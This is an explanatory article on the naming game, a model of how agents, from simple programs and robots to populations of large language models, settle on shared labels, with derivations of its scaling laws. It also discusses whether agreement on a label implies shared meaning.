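# The naming game as a model of how AI systems agree on labels, and whether those labels mean what people mean

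## What is the naming game, and what does it take for granted about meaning?

The naming game is a mathematical model of how a group comes to share a name for something when nobody chooses one for them. In most studies, the members of the group, called agents, are very simple computer programs. Two agents meet, one offers a name for an object, and both update their memories according to whether the second agent already had that name. Then another random pair meets. After enough meetings, the whole population uses one name.

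The naming game belongs to semiotic dynamics, the study of how populations create, spread and settle on signs and their meanings. *Semiotic Dynamics for Embodied Agents* (Steels, 2006) compares the game's role in this field to that of the prisoner's dilemma in sociology and economics. The field covers more than the game. Its subjects include new words, new meanings and shifts in the relation between language and meaning, according to *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), a review of how physicists model group behaviour.

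Users of the bookmarking website del.icio.us could tag their bookmarks with any keywords they liked. *Collaborative Tagging and Semiotic Dynamics*, by Cattuto, Loreto and Pietronero, describes how a common set of tags emerged without explicit coordination. Steels notes that among pure synonyms such as "New York", "NY" and "NYC", one tag typically displaces the others. That tag is a convention, a shared practice that could just as well have been different and that each person follows because the others do.

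The agents can also be large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of these models play a version of the game, and the groups settled on one name although the models were not told to agree as a group. Such models increasingly work in teams and exchange messages, so the words they settle on have practical consequences. The rules of the game don't determine whether the models also mean the same thing by those words.

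### From pointing robots to a physicist's model

Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher in Brussels, built the early versions of the naming game in the mid-1990s. In his *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1995), agents sat on a grid and tried to identify one another by name or by position ("front", "left", "behind"). A dialogue could open with one agent pointing at the agent it had in mind. It then used its word for that agent, if it had one, the partner replied with its own word, and the first agent confirmed or rejected the reply. Agents changed their words at random, but the more a word had succeeded, the less often they changed it. In one run with five agents, there was hardly any agreement after 200 conversations, but after another 300, all five used "ti" for the same agent.

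Steels borrowed the idea of a language game from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who saw using words as a move in a shared activity. Steels acknowledged that his experiment covered how agents develop a vocabulary to express what they perceive, but not how those perceptions had become meaningful.

Researchers soon tried the game on physical robots. In *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents*, Steels and Vogt used small Lego vehicles with light and infrared sensors. These robots also had to form their own distinctions between objects. Two robots approached each other and scanned their surroundings, and the speaker chose a topic, such as the charging station. The robots had nothing to point with, so the speaker turned its body towards the topic, and the hearer worked out the direction by counting the infrared beams that swept past. Neither robot used a word until the hearer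 had identified the topic.

A larger experiment, called Talking Heads, reversed that order. Cameras faced a whiteboard covered in geometric figures. The speaker indicated a rough area and gave a word, and the hearer aimed its camera at the figure it took the word to mean. If the guess was wrong, the speaker pointed to the right figure. According to Steels, thousands of agents played close to half a million of these games. This is a referential game, in which a speaker describes a target and a hearer must pick it out from several items, so the hearer can fail by choosing the wrong one.

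Agents in earlier versions of the naming game typically kept a score for every word and preferred the one that had worked best. In 2006, Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, a group of physicists working with Steels, removed the scores in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. They wanted agents with as little processing power as possible, so that the results would set a lower bound on what agents need in order to agree. Baronchelli (2017) concedes in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* that scores may well be more realistic as psychology, but a population reaches agreement without them.

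### The rules, and a run with three agents

Each agent has an inventory, the list of candidate names it remembers for one thing. All inventories start empty. At each step, two agents are chosen at random, one as the speaker and the other as the hearer. In the simplest case the population is well-mixed, meaning that any two agents are equally likely to meet. The pair then plays as follows.

1. The speaker picks a name at random from its inventory, or invents one if the inventory is empty, and sends it to the hearer.
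2. The hearer checks whether its own inventory contains that name.
3. If it does, the game is a success, and both agents delete every name except that one.
4. If it does not, the game is a failure, and the hearer adds the name to its inventory. The speaker's inventory stays as it was.

Three agents, A, B and C, are enough to see the rules at work.

| Game | What happens | Result | A holds | B holds | C holds |
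|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents "ba" and sends it to B | failure | ba | ba | nothing |
| 2 | C invents "ku" and sends it to A | failure | ba, ku | ba | ku |
| 3 | A sends "ba" to B | success | ba | ba | ku |
| 4 | B sends "ba" to C | failure | ba | ba | ku, ba |
| 5 | A sends "ba" to C | success | ba | ba | ba |

After five games the population has reached consensus, meaning that every agent uses the same label for the same item. (A label is the word or symbol an agent uses for something; in the basic game, labels and names are the same.) Nothing can change after this, because each agent has only one name to send and every hearer already has it.

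In this run, a failed game copies a name into one more agent's memory, as in games 1, 2 and 4. A successful game deletes any competing names from the two players' memories, so A loses "ku" in game 3 without C taking part. No agent ever sees another's inventory or counts how many others use a name.

The outcome also depended on chance. In game 3, A held both names and chose between them at random. If A had sent "ku", B would have stored it, and "ku" would have been in all three inventories and "ba" in only two. "ku", which eventually lost, would then have been more likely to win. With thousands of agents, the same rules still lead to a single name, though the time this takes grows faster than the population.

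Later experiments change these rules and use some additional terms. A committed agent always uses the same label. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents needed to overturn an established convention. Collective bias is a preference for one label that appears in a population's outcomes but is weaker or absent in its individual members. In the basic game, "ba" and "ku" are equally likely to become the convention. Ashery and colleagues had language models choose from a list of letters and found that some letters won far more often than others, in some cases even though single agents showed no significant preference on their first move.

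### One object, and a finger to point at it

The 2006 paper makes two assumptions that settle questions of meaning before the game begins. One is that no word ever comes to stand for two things. Baronchelli and colleagues suppose that there are so many possible words that two agents will practically never invent the same one for different objects. Names for a cup then never get mixed up with names for a spoon, and a population with a hundred objects to name is playing a hundred separate games. A theorist loses nothing by studying one of them, so the minimal game has a single object, and the run above could be described without saying what "ba" named.

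The mathematics is sound, but real languages contain many homonyms (one word with several meanings) and very few true synonyms, while the game produces many synonyms and no homonyms. Baronchelli and colleagues raise this point themselves and reply that homonyms disappear once words are considered in context. Somebody fishing from a river bank, for example, won't confuse it with a lender. This is a fair reply, but it works only if speaker and hearer are in the same context, which is already a good part of what it takes to understand each other. It also fits invented words such as "ba", which have no history, better than English words, which keep all their existing uses when a language model picks them.

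The other assumption is that the two agents can use actions to find out which object was meant. The speaker names an object it wants, and the hearer hands it over. If the name is new to the hearer, the speaker points to the object or fetches it, so the hearer always links the new name to the right object. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008) explain in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* that homonymy becomes unavoidable when there is no precise feedback and more than one meaning fits the situation. Avoiding homonyms therefore depends on this feedback as well as on the large stock of words.

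Loetzsch argues in *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots* that pointing shows which object a speaker has in mind, but not whether a new word refers to the object's colour, its size or some combination. He connects this with a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist walks through a forest with a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit appears, the speaker points and says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "dinner" or "let's go hunting". Agents in the naming game avoid this problem because the simulated world gives them all the same list of objects, and a name can only refer to a whole object.

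The minimal game also changes what counts as success. In the version that Steels describes, the hearer points to the object it associates with the name, and the game succeeds if that is the object the speaker chose. In the minimal game, the hearer only checks whether the name is in its inventory. With one object in the world, the two tests always give the same result, so the simplification is harmless there. But a high success rate in the minimal game is evidence only of shared names. Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues acknowledge in *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* that such models work at a "purely semiotic level" and neglect the semantic relations between symbols and meanings.

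*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the classical rules but uses a language model to make the hearer's decision. The prompt gives the model its current list of words and one proposed word, and asks whether to add the word to the list. It doesn't mention any object that the words might name. The populations still converged on a single word in most of the settings tried, so a population can agree on a word that names nothing.

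The naming game shows how agents come to share a label. It assumes from the start that they share a referent, the thing or set of things that the label picks out. That assumption is acceptable in a theory of conventions, and Loetzsch observes that researchers now use the game for any trait a population negotiates, including preferences and beliefs. The assumption becomes a problem when someone takes agreement on a label to mean that the agents understand it.

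### Three things "they agree" can mean

Suppose a company has several AI agents sort its customers' help desk messages. At first, some label the pressing ones "priority", while others use "P1" or "urgent". After a week of passing messages to each other, they all use "urgent".

The agents now have the same label, which anyone can confirm by counting words in the log. This is the kind of agreement the naming game describes.

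Whether "urgent" has the same referent for all the agents depends on which tickets they apply it to. One agent might apply it to every message from a customer who cannot log in, and another to every message in an angry tone. Both would label an angry message from a locked-out customer "urgent", and the exchange would count as a success. Only the first would apply the label to a polite message about the same problem. The two agents have different concepts, where a concept is whatever inside an agent decides which things it applies a label to, including new and borderline cases. In Steels's games, the speaker would point to what it meant, which could reveal the mismatch. At the help desk, the second agent moves the ticket up the queue, and neither agent gets any sign of what the other was responding to.

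Past agreement is weak evidence that agents share a concept, because two different concepts can match on every ticket so far and differ on the next. A better test is to give each agent the same new cases separately. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) does something similar with pictures. Artificial agents learn Lewis Carroll's nonsense words, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", from a limited set of example images. Vera then checks whether an agent can name new images, and whether it can pick a fitting image from a pool when given a word. Both checks test grounding, which is the link, through perception, action or use, between a label and the things it applies to. The inventories in the minimal game contain nothing that such a test could examine.

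Agents can pass this kind of test and still be useless to the people they work for. Suppose every agent at the help desk applies the label "urgent" to messages with capital letters and exclamation marks. The agents agree on every ticket and will keep agreeing on new ones. But the staff use "urgent" for cases where a customer would lose money or data by waiting. To mean what people mean by a label, agents must apply it to the same cases as the people whose usage is the standard, including cases the agents haven't seen before.

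These kinds of agreement are only partly linked. If every agent uses "urgent" as the staff do, the agents must also agree with one another about which tickets it covers, but they can agree perfectly with one another without matching any person's usage. Agents can also pick out the same tickets with different labels, as when one writes "P1" on exactly the tickets that another calls "urgent". Whether a label matches human meaning also depends on whose usage sets the standard. Customers, support staff and the finance department may each apply "urgent" to different tickets, and an agent that follows one group's usage will then be wrong by the others' standards.

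## How does one word win without anyone choosing it?

In the three-agent run, "ba" beat "ku" partly because of a lucky draw. A population of 10,000 agents starts with thousands of competing names and settles on one in three phases: a short burst of invention, a long period in which most games fail but the agents' inventories slowly grow more alike, and a sudden drop to a single name.

### Invention and the long wait

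An agent invents a name only if it speaks in its first game, because an agent that listens first learns a name from the speaker. Each agent is equally likely to start in either role, so about half of them invent a name. A population of N agents therefore invents about N/2 different names, which is 500 for 1,000 agents and 5,000 for 10,000.

This burst ends quickly. With N agents, a round is N games, so each agent speaks once per round on average. Foxall (2017), in *The Naming Game on the complete graph*, proved that invention ends after about ½ ln N rounds, which is roughly 3,500 games for 1,000 agents and 46,000 for 10,000.

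For a long time afterwards the number of different names hardly changes, but nearly every game fails, so copies of those names multiply. At this stage two agents usually share a name only if they have met before. After t games among N agents, about t pairs have met out of roughly N²/2 possible pairs, so the chance of success grows in proportion to t/N². In their 2006 simulations, Baronchelli and colleagues measured a success rate of about 3t/N² up to the transition. With 1,000 agents, the success rate after 10,000 games is about 3%.

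Memory cannot fill up forever, because a success deletes more names when inventories are fuller. Suppose each agent holds k names on average. There are N/2 different names around, so the hearer knows the one it is sent with a probability of about 2k/N. A failure adds one name to the population's total, and a success removes about 2k, since both players delete all but one. The total stops growing when gains and losses balance:

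1 − 2k/N = (2k/N) × 2k

For large N the left side is close to 1, so 4k² ≈ N and k ≈ √N/2. Memory per agent at the peak therefore grows as √N, and the population's total grows as N × √N, or N^(3/2). The success rate at that point is about 1/√N. Setting 3t/N² to roughly this value gives a peak time that also grows as N^(3/2).

This calculation treats inventories as independent, but agents that have talked tend to share names. The exponent is more trustworthy than the factor of ½. In simulations, the exponent is about 1.5 for the peak memory, the time of the peak and the time to consensus.

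In one run with 10,000 agents, Baronchelli and colleagues (2008) recorded the peak after 620,000 games and consensus after 1.3 million. The table scales those two times down by the N^(3/2) law to estimate them for 1,000 agents.

| | Growth | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different names after invention | N/2 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Names per agent at the peak (rough estimate) | √N | 16 | 50 |
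| Games until the peak | N^(3/2) | 20,000 | 620,000 |
| Success rate at the peak, from 3t/N² | 1/√N | 6% | 2% |
| Games until consensus | N^(3/2) | 41,000 | 1.3 million |

A group with ten times as many agents typically needs about 32 times as many games, but each agent takes part in only about three times as many (about 260 instead of 80). Runs of the same size vary considerably, and an early peak is a poor predictor of an early consensus.

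The growing memory is a drawback. Baronchelli points out that the amount each agent needs increases without limit as the population grows. This happens because any agent can meet any other. On lattices and other networks where agents have only a few partners, the memory each agent needs stays bounded.

### The collapse

At the peak, only a few games in a hundred succeed, but each success deletes dozens of names from the two agents' inventories. A name that many agents hold is more likely to produce a success, which leaves both agents with only that name. They then repeat it whenever they speak, until they pick up another.

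In the 2006 simulations, the popularity of names first followed a power law, with a few common names and a long tail of rare ones. Shortly before the transition, the most common name rose above that curve. The success rate then rose sharply, following the same S-shaped curve that linguists see when a new word spreads among people.

The transition looks sharper in larger populations because the collapse takes up a smaller share of the run. Baronchelli and colleagues found that for N agents, the number of games in the collapse grows as N^(5/4), while the number in the whole run grows as N^(3/2), so the collapse's share shrinks as N^(−1/4). If that share were 10% for 10,000 agents, it would be about 18% for 1,000 and 3% for a million.

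The physicists' explanation for the 5/4 exponent assumes that, just before the transition, every agent already holds the winning name. Each time two agents succeed with that name, both delete every other name they hold. To calculate how fast the other names disappear, the physicists needed the distribution of inventory sizes, which they took from simulations, so the explanation is part theory and part measurement.

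Foxall proved that the number of different names stays close to N/2 until nearly √N rounds have passed, so consensus can't come much sooner than N^(3/2) games. The proof doesn't cover the main part of the collapse, and only simulations and scaling arguments so far suggest that consensus comes no later than this.

### Why consensus always comes

A short proof in the 2006 paper shows that a population cannot get stuck with several names forever. From any state, one agent could speak twice in a row to each of the others, always using the same name. The first game ensures that the hearer has that name, and the second removes any others. This sequence of 2(N − 1) games therefore brings the population to consensus.

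The game picks players and names at random, so a sequence like this always has some chance of happening. Let p be the smallest such chance over all possible states. The probability that the population still has no consensus after k stretches of 2(N − 1) games is at most (1 − p)^k, which goes to zero as k grows. The population therefore eventually reaches consensus with probability 1.

The proof doesn't help predict when agents will reach consensus. With 1,000 agents, any one sequence of the kind used in the proof has a probability below 1 in 10^11,000. Real runs reach consensus in a far likelier way, as the agents' vocabularies increasingly overlap.

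The winner isn't certain in advance, but names invented early have a large advantage because they have longer to spread. In 100,000 simulated runs with 1,000 agents, Baronchelli and colleagues found that a name's chance of winning fell exponentially with the time of its invention, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 150 games or so. On that fit, names from the first 150 games win about 63% of the time, although they make up only about a quarter of all the names invented. Populations in which every agent began with a different name also converged, so consensus doesn't depend on one name having a head start.

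### When two names remain

Once only two names are left, A and B, a few equations describe the whole population. Let x be the share of agents that hold only A, y the share that hold only B, and z the share that hold both. With time in rounds, and a population large enough for chance to average out, the shares change as follows:

dx/dt = −xy + z² + xz

dy/dt = −xy + z² + yz

The first term, −xy, covers meetings in which an agent with only B speaks to an agent with only A. The hearer stores B and leaves the A-only group. The z² term covers meetings between two agents that hold both names. These meetings always succeed, and half the time both agents end up with only A.

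The xz term is the net result of meetings between an A-only agent and an agent with both names:

- If the A-only agent speaks, its partner drops B. This adds xz to the rate.
- If the agent with both names speaks and says A, it drops B itself. This happens half the time and adds ½xz.
- If it says B instead, the A-only agent stores B and leaves the group. This subtracts ½xz.

The total is 1 + ½ − ½ = 1 times xz. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes everything that A and B have in common:

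d(x − y)/dt = z(x − y)

Since z can't be negative, whichever name is ahead pulls further ahead as long as some agents hold both.

If half the agents hold only name A (x = 0.5), 40% hold only B (y = 0.4) and 10% hold both (z = 0.1), then dx/dt = −0.20 + 0.01 + 0.05 = −0.14 and dy/dt = −0.20 + 0.01 + 0.04 = −0.15. Both single-name groups shrink at first because their members learn the other name, but the B group shrinks faster. A's lead of 0.10 therefore grows at z(x − y) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per round. In a population of 1,000, A's lead of 100 agents initially grows by about ten agents per 1,000 games. The growth then speeds up as more agents hold both names.

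An exact tie would last forever in these equations, settling at x = y ≈ 0.38 and z ≈ 0.24. (The 2008 paper gives 0.18 for the single-name groups, but that value doesn't satisfy its own equations.) In a real population, a few chance games break the tie, and the lead then tends to grow. Foxall proved that even from the worst starting point, it takes only about 3.1 × ln N rounds for one of two names to win, or about 29 rounds for 10,000 agents. In the voter model, an older model in which each agent remembers only the last opinion it heard, a lead is as likely to shrink as to grow, and agreement takes on the order of N rounds.

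The same equations describe two populations that have each settled on a name and then merge. The larger one imposes its name, however small the difference in size. With a finite number of agents, the smaller group sometimes wins by luck, but in the simulations this happened less often as the total number of agents grew.

### Agents that hesitate

*Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics*, by Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues, changes the minimal game so that after a success, both players delete the competing names with probability β and otherwise change nothing. Setting β = 1 restores the minimal game.

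Hesitation weakens only the processes that delete names. In the xz term, the gains of 1 and ½ become β and β/2, while the loss of ½ stays as it was, because a hearer always stores a name that is new to it. The net factor is 3β/2 − ½, and the lead now changes as

d(x − y)/dt = ((3β − 1)/2) × z(x − y)

The factor is positive only if β is above 1/3. At β = 0.5 it is 0.25, so a lead still grows, but at a quarter of the normal rate for the same z. At β = 0.2 it is −0.2, and a lead shrinks because agents pick up the rival name faster than successes remove it. The equations then settle with about 21% of agents holding only A, 21% only B and 58% both. Individual agents keep changing their inventories, but the shares stay steady.

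Simulations with many names agreed with the threshold, as the time to consensus grew without limit when β fell towards 1/3. Just below 1/3, two names persisted, and more persisted as β fell further. At β = 0, agents never delete names, so every agent ends up with every name.

The proof that consensus always comes still holds for any β above zero, because a long enough run of lucky games remains possible. But below the threshold the drift is away from consensus, and a large population takes so long to reach it that the names coexist in practice. The threshold matters beyond this model because the equations that De Nobili and colleagues use for populations of language models include the β rule as a special case.

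### Other ways to update

In the minimal game, both players update after a success, so the speaker has to find out whether the hearer knew the name. Baronchelli (2010) tested what happens when only one of them updates, in *Role of feedback and broadcasting in the naming game*.

If only the hearer updates, the gain of ½ from speakers dropping a name disappears. The lead still grows, with a factor of 1 − ½ = ½, and the time to consensus still scales as N^(3/2). This version tolerates less hesitation because β must be above ½. If only the speaker updates, the gain of 1 from hearers disappears, and the factor is ½ − ½ = 0. A lead has no tendency to grow even when β = 1, so the population reaches consensus only through random drift, which takes a time that scales roughly as N².

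So the speaker doesn't need to hear whether it was understood. Baronchelli limits this finding to the minimal game, which leaves out homonyms. Feedback remains essential in language games more generally.

Without that need for feedback, one speaker can also address many hearers at once. In a fully mixed population, the first speaker would send its name to everyone and the game would be over, so Baronchelli tested broadcasting on networks, with each speaker addressing all its neighbours. Where a few agents had very many links, the time to consensus grew as about N^1.1, compared with N^1.4 for ordinary pairwise games. Broadcasting used slightly more memory there, with the total growing as N^1.1 instead of N. On networks where agents had similar numbers of links, broadcasting did not improve how the time scaled.

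In *Strategies for fast convergence in semiotic dynamics*, Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues replaced the speaker's random choice of name with fixed rules. Repeating the last name heard helps early on, because fewer names circulate and more agents know each one. Later it slows agreement, because losing names keep getting passed on. If speakers instead repeat the name that last succeeded, the number of names before the peak is no lower, but the collapse to a single name is faster. The best rule combined the two by having each agent use the last name it heard until its first success, and the name of its latest success from then on.

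| Rule, in a well-mixed population | Total names at the peak | Games to consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal game | N^1.5 | N^1.5 |
| Only the hearer updates | N^1.5 | N^1.5 |
| Only the speaker updates | N^1.5 | about N² |
| Speaker repeats the last name heard | N^1.3 | N² |
| Speaker repeats its last successful name | N^1.5 | N^1.5, but only N^1.15 after the peak |
| Last name heard, then last successful name | N^1.3 | N^1.3 |

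For 10,000 agents, the difference between N^1.5 and N^1.3 is a factor of about six, if the constants are similar.

Older versions of the game give every word a score, which helps less than the added complexity suggests. Loetzsch compared several versions in a game with ten objects. In the standard version, a success raises a word's score by 0.1 and lowers its competitors' scores by 0.2, and a failure lowers the word's own score by 0.1. Agents that instead deleted all competitors at the first success, as in the minimal game, reached complete success a little later, but they needed less memory, with a peak of about 16 words per agent, and kept no scores.

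The exact size of the score changes hardly mattered, as long as a successful word also lowered the scores of its competitors. When Loetzsch let scores change only for the word in use, communication still succeeded, but the agents never settled on one name per object. Each was left with about 33 words for the ten objects, because several names for the same object had reached the top score and speakers kept choosing among them at random.

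## Do populations of language models follow the same dynamics?

Populations of language models broadly follow the same dynamics as the much simpler programs in the minimal naming game. Copies of a model that interact in pairs usually end up sharing one name. But the model and the wording of its prompt affect which name they settle on, how quickly they do so, and how many agents committed to another name it takes to replace it.

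### Letters, points and a memory of five games

Ashery and colleagues built each population from copies of a single model. They tested Meta's Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The standard population had 24 agents. In each game, two randomly drawn agents each chose a letter from a pool of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50.

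In this game, each agent's prompt lists its last five games, with both players' choices and the points they earned. There is no speaker, hearer or inventory. The prompt describes a 100-round partnership between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and asks which letter Player 1 should pick to collect the most points. It doesn't mention a population and labels every past partner Player 2, so five different partners appear to be one who may keep changing letters.

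The researchers shuffled the list of letters for each agent before every game to keep agents from coordinating by picking the first one. They also asked for the letter before the reason, so that writing the reason could not influence the choice. The models' accuracy was nearly always above 80% on questions about the rules and the history of play, though Llama-2 was poor at counting its own past choices.

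Populations of all four models reached consensus. Three did so by round 15, or 360 games among 24 agents (about 30 per agent), while Llama-2 took longer. At first most games failed and several letters were about equally popular, and then one letter quickly took over. The success rate followed roughly the same curve as in the minimal naming game with the same numbers of agents and names. Populations of 200 Llama-3 agents also reached consensus, as did populations that could choose from the whole alphabet.

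Larger populations needed about as many rounds as smaller ones. In the minimal game the number of rounds grows as √N, but that law applies when agents invent names freely, so that larger populations start with more names. With a fixed pool of letters, a closer comparison is the game with only two competing names, where the number of rounds grows as ln N. Going from 24 to 200 agents multiplies √N by 2.9 but ln N by only 1.7, and the smaller increase is easier to miss in noisy runs.

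*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) explains that the research aimed to find out how pairs that have settled on different names come to produce one name for everybody, rather than why a model repeats a letter that has just earned it 100 points, which may seem trivial. The classical model also sets out to explain how everybody comes to use one name.

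### A preference that single agents don't show

When Llama-3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked "A" on their first move, and their populations then settled on "A". The minimal game behaves the same way if its agents start with a preference.

The results with only two letters, Q and M, are harder to explain. None of the four models chose either letter significantly more often on its first move. Yet Ashery and colleagues found that M won all 40 runs with Llama-3, all 40 with Llama-3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama-2. With Claude it won 26 of 40, which is weak evidence of a collective bias, since 40 fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. The choice of letters also mattered, as Llama-3 populations settled on X rather than Y in all 40 runs, but on F rather than J in only 24.

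To find where the bias came from, the researchers recorded what a Llama-3.1 agent chose after each possible short history. If the agent had no built-in preference between M and Q, the two columns below would match.

| What the agent remembers about a name | Chance it picks the name if it is M | Chance if it is Q |
|---|---|---|
| It used the name once, and the partner matched it | 99.0% | 99.7% |
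| It used the other name once, and the partner used this one | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| It matched on the other name, then met a partner using this one | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| It used this name and failed, then switched and met a partner using this one | 84.8% | 45.1% |

After one game, the differences nearly cancel out, and agents pick M 48.7% of the time. By their third choice they pick it 56.3% of the time, mostly because of the last row, where an agent has failed with both letters. As more agents use M, more games with M succeed, and agents almost always repeat a success. A test on an agent with no history would not detect this bias.

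The version of Llama-3.1 without instruction tuning (the later training that makes a model follow requests) also developed a preference between two random strings. It chose one of them 50.6% of the time on the first move and 63% on the second. But it was much less likely than the tuned version to repeat a successful choice. After a match on the less favoured string, it chose that string again only 47% of the time. The tendency to repeat successful choices, which drives populations towards consensus, therefore seems to depend a good deal on instruction tuning.

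### How many stubborn agents it takes

The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned each convention.

| Model | Population | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
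| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites a critical mass of 25% in experiments with people and 10% to 40% in theoretical models. The range for language models is much wider, though the 2% figure comes from a different set-up, with 48 agents, a memory of three games instead of five, and only three runs. But even among the three models tested under the same conditions, the critical mass needed to overturn M ranged from 21% to 67%. Claude's populations, which had the weakest preference for M, had the same critical mass in both directions, close to the 25% found in people.

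The zero for Llama-3.1 clearly departs from the classical model. In the minimal game, consensus is permanent unless someone adds committed agents. With Llama-3.1, agents whose memories contained only successful games with Q began using M anyway, and the whole population switched without any committed agents.

### A hearer that makes mistakes

Ashery and colleagues changed several rules of the minimal game at once, so it is hard to tell what each change does. De Nobili and colleagues changed only one, replacing the hearer's inventory check with a language model's yes-or-no answer. A yes counts as a success and a no as a failure, and the agents then update their inventories as in the minimal game.

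Two probabilities then describe the hearer:

- π is the probability of a yes when the word is already in the hearer's inventory.
- φ is the probability of a yes when it is not.

In the minimal game, π = 1 and φ = 0. When π is lower, some successes go unrecognised, and no names are deleted after them. When φ is higher, hearers more often throw away their whole inventory and adopt a word they have never seen.

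The equations for two competing names, A and B, show how much error a population can tolerate. As before, x, y and z are the shares of agents that hold only A, only B and both. When a hearer is offered a name it knows, π has the same effect as β did for hesitant agents, so this case contributes (3π − 1)/2 to the growth of one name's lead over the other.

The effect of φ is new. Suppose an agent with both names speaks to an agent with only A. Half the time it says B, and with probability φ the hearer accepts, which leaves both agents with only B. These meetings happen at a rate of xz, so B gains 2 × ½ × φ × xz = φxz. By the same route, A gains φyz from agents that held only B. If A is ahead, x is larger than y, and the mistakes help B more than A. The lead therefore changes as

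d(x − y)/dt = ½(3π − 2φ − 1) × z(x − y)

A lead grows only if 3π − 2φ − 1 is above zero. When φ = 0, π must be above 1/3, the threshold that Baronchelli and colleagues found for hesitant agents. Each increase of 0.1 in φ raises the required π by about 0.07.

De Nobili and colleagues measured both rates in populations of 150 agents, using three small models. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.05 to 2.0, and found three kinds of listener.

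| Model | Kind of listener | π, from lowest to highest temperature | φ | 3π − 2φ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | permissive | 1.0 to 0.55 | up to 0.50 early in hot runs, then falling | about 2 when cold, −0.35 early in hot runs |
| Mistral 7B | near-deterministic | about 1.0 throughout | at most about 0.15, and only early | about 2 |
| Phi-3 14B | conservative | 0.75 to 0.30 | close to 0 | 1.25 to −0.10 |

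For Llama at the highest temperature, the sum is 3 × 0.55 − 2 × 0.50 − 1 = −0.35, so a lead should shrink. But the 0.50 is an early value, and φ fell as the agents' vocabularies grew more alike. With π at 0.55, the sum turns positive once φ drops below 0.325, and it would reach 0.65 if φ fell to zero. This fits the simulations, where high-temperature populations made little progress at first and then converged, taking about four times as long as low-temperature ones. For Mistral, temperature made almost no difference to convergence time.

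Phi-3 agreed at the highest temperature and failed to agree at the lowest, the opposite of what the condition implies. At a temperature of 2.0, inventories shrank to about one word within roughly 10,000 games. At 0.05, agents still held around 30 words each when the simulation stopped after 175,000 games.

De Nobili and colleagues nonetheless write that "consensus is always reached". Their Phi-3 results contradict this, and their plots mark settings in which at least one run had not finished. Some runs may reach consensus at every temperature, but not every run does. The researchers explain that Phi-3 could agree at high temperature with the sum slightly below zero because the threshold is sharp only in very large populations and the rates change during a run. For the low-temperature runs, they point to the long inventories, which a two-name equation leaves out. But they report only about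 seven different words in circulation when agents held more than 30 each, so either the inventories contained repeats or the averages combine very different runs.

The results may also depend on how the question is worded. The model sees its list of words and is asked, "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the proposed word. A literal reader would say yes to a new word and no to a familiar one, which gives π = 0 and φ = 1. But the program treats a yes as recognition and clears the list, and it adds the word after a no. De Nobili and colleagues accept that another wording, such as asking whether the word is already in the list, could shift both rates, but they did not test one. "Permissive" and "conservative" therefore describe how a model responds to this prompt, and may not describe the model in general.

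### Twelve models and a doubtful yardstick

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open models in a game similar to that of Ashery and colleagues, with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five games. A population counted as having a convention once 95% of its last 50 games were matches, so reaching one took at least 50 games.

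Eight models formed a convention in every run, and Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B did so in 90% of runs. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen1.5-7B never did. Six models finished in 50 games, the minimum. Bin Tareaf kept the full record for five of these six, and in those five the agents matched in each of the first 20 games, always on the first name in the list. Every agent saw the names in the same order, and the program replaced unreadable answers with the first name.

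Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list and repeated the test with eight models. Seven still converged in every run. The five fast models now needed 75 to 129 games, and Gemma-2 needed 250 instead of 130. Qwen2.5-7B failed in one of its three runs and was far slower in the other two. Even so, the models that converged were 2 to 28 times faster than the minimal naming game, for which Bin Tareaf reports a median of 2,076 games.

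That median looks too high. Since 10,000 agents needed 1.3 million games, the N^(3/2) law implies about 150 games for 24 agents. The law is only approximate for so few agents, but Ashery and colleagues also found that the classical game was about as fast as models that agreed within about 360 games. Compared with 150 to 360 games, the five fast models were still quicker, but by a factor of between about 1 and 5. Gemma-2 was no faster than the classical game, and Qwen2.5-7B was slower. The benchmark is better evidence that most of these models can agree than that they agree much faster than agents following the classical rules.

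Bin Tareaf's experiments are also good evidence that small changes to a prompt can affect whether agents form a convention. Each agent's prompt included a short description of its character. When Bin Tareaf wrote the description as a table instead of a sentence, Phi-3-mini went from forming a convention in 90% of runs to never forming one. When the description made the character self-interested, Llama-3.1-8B went from never forming a convention to always forming one. The larger Llama-3-70B was less sensitive to the prompt, and its populations still reached a biased consensus when Ashery and colleagues rewrote the rules as a story or as bullet points.

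The benchmark's tests with committed agents did not reproduce the human result either. Bin Tareaf takes the human critical mass to be 21% to 25% and could estimate a critical mass for seven models. Two of these tipped at 20%, and the other five needed at least 30%. In two more models, even 40% was not enough to tip the population.

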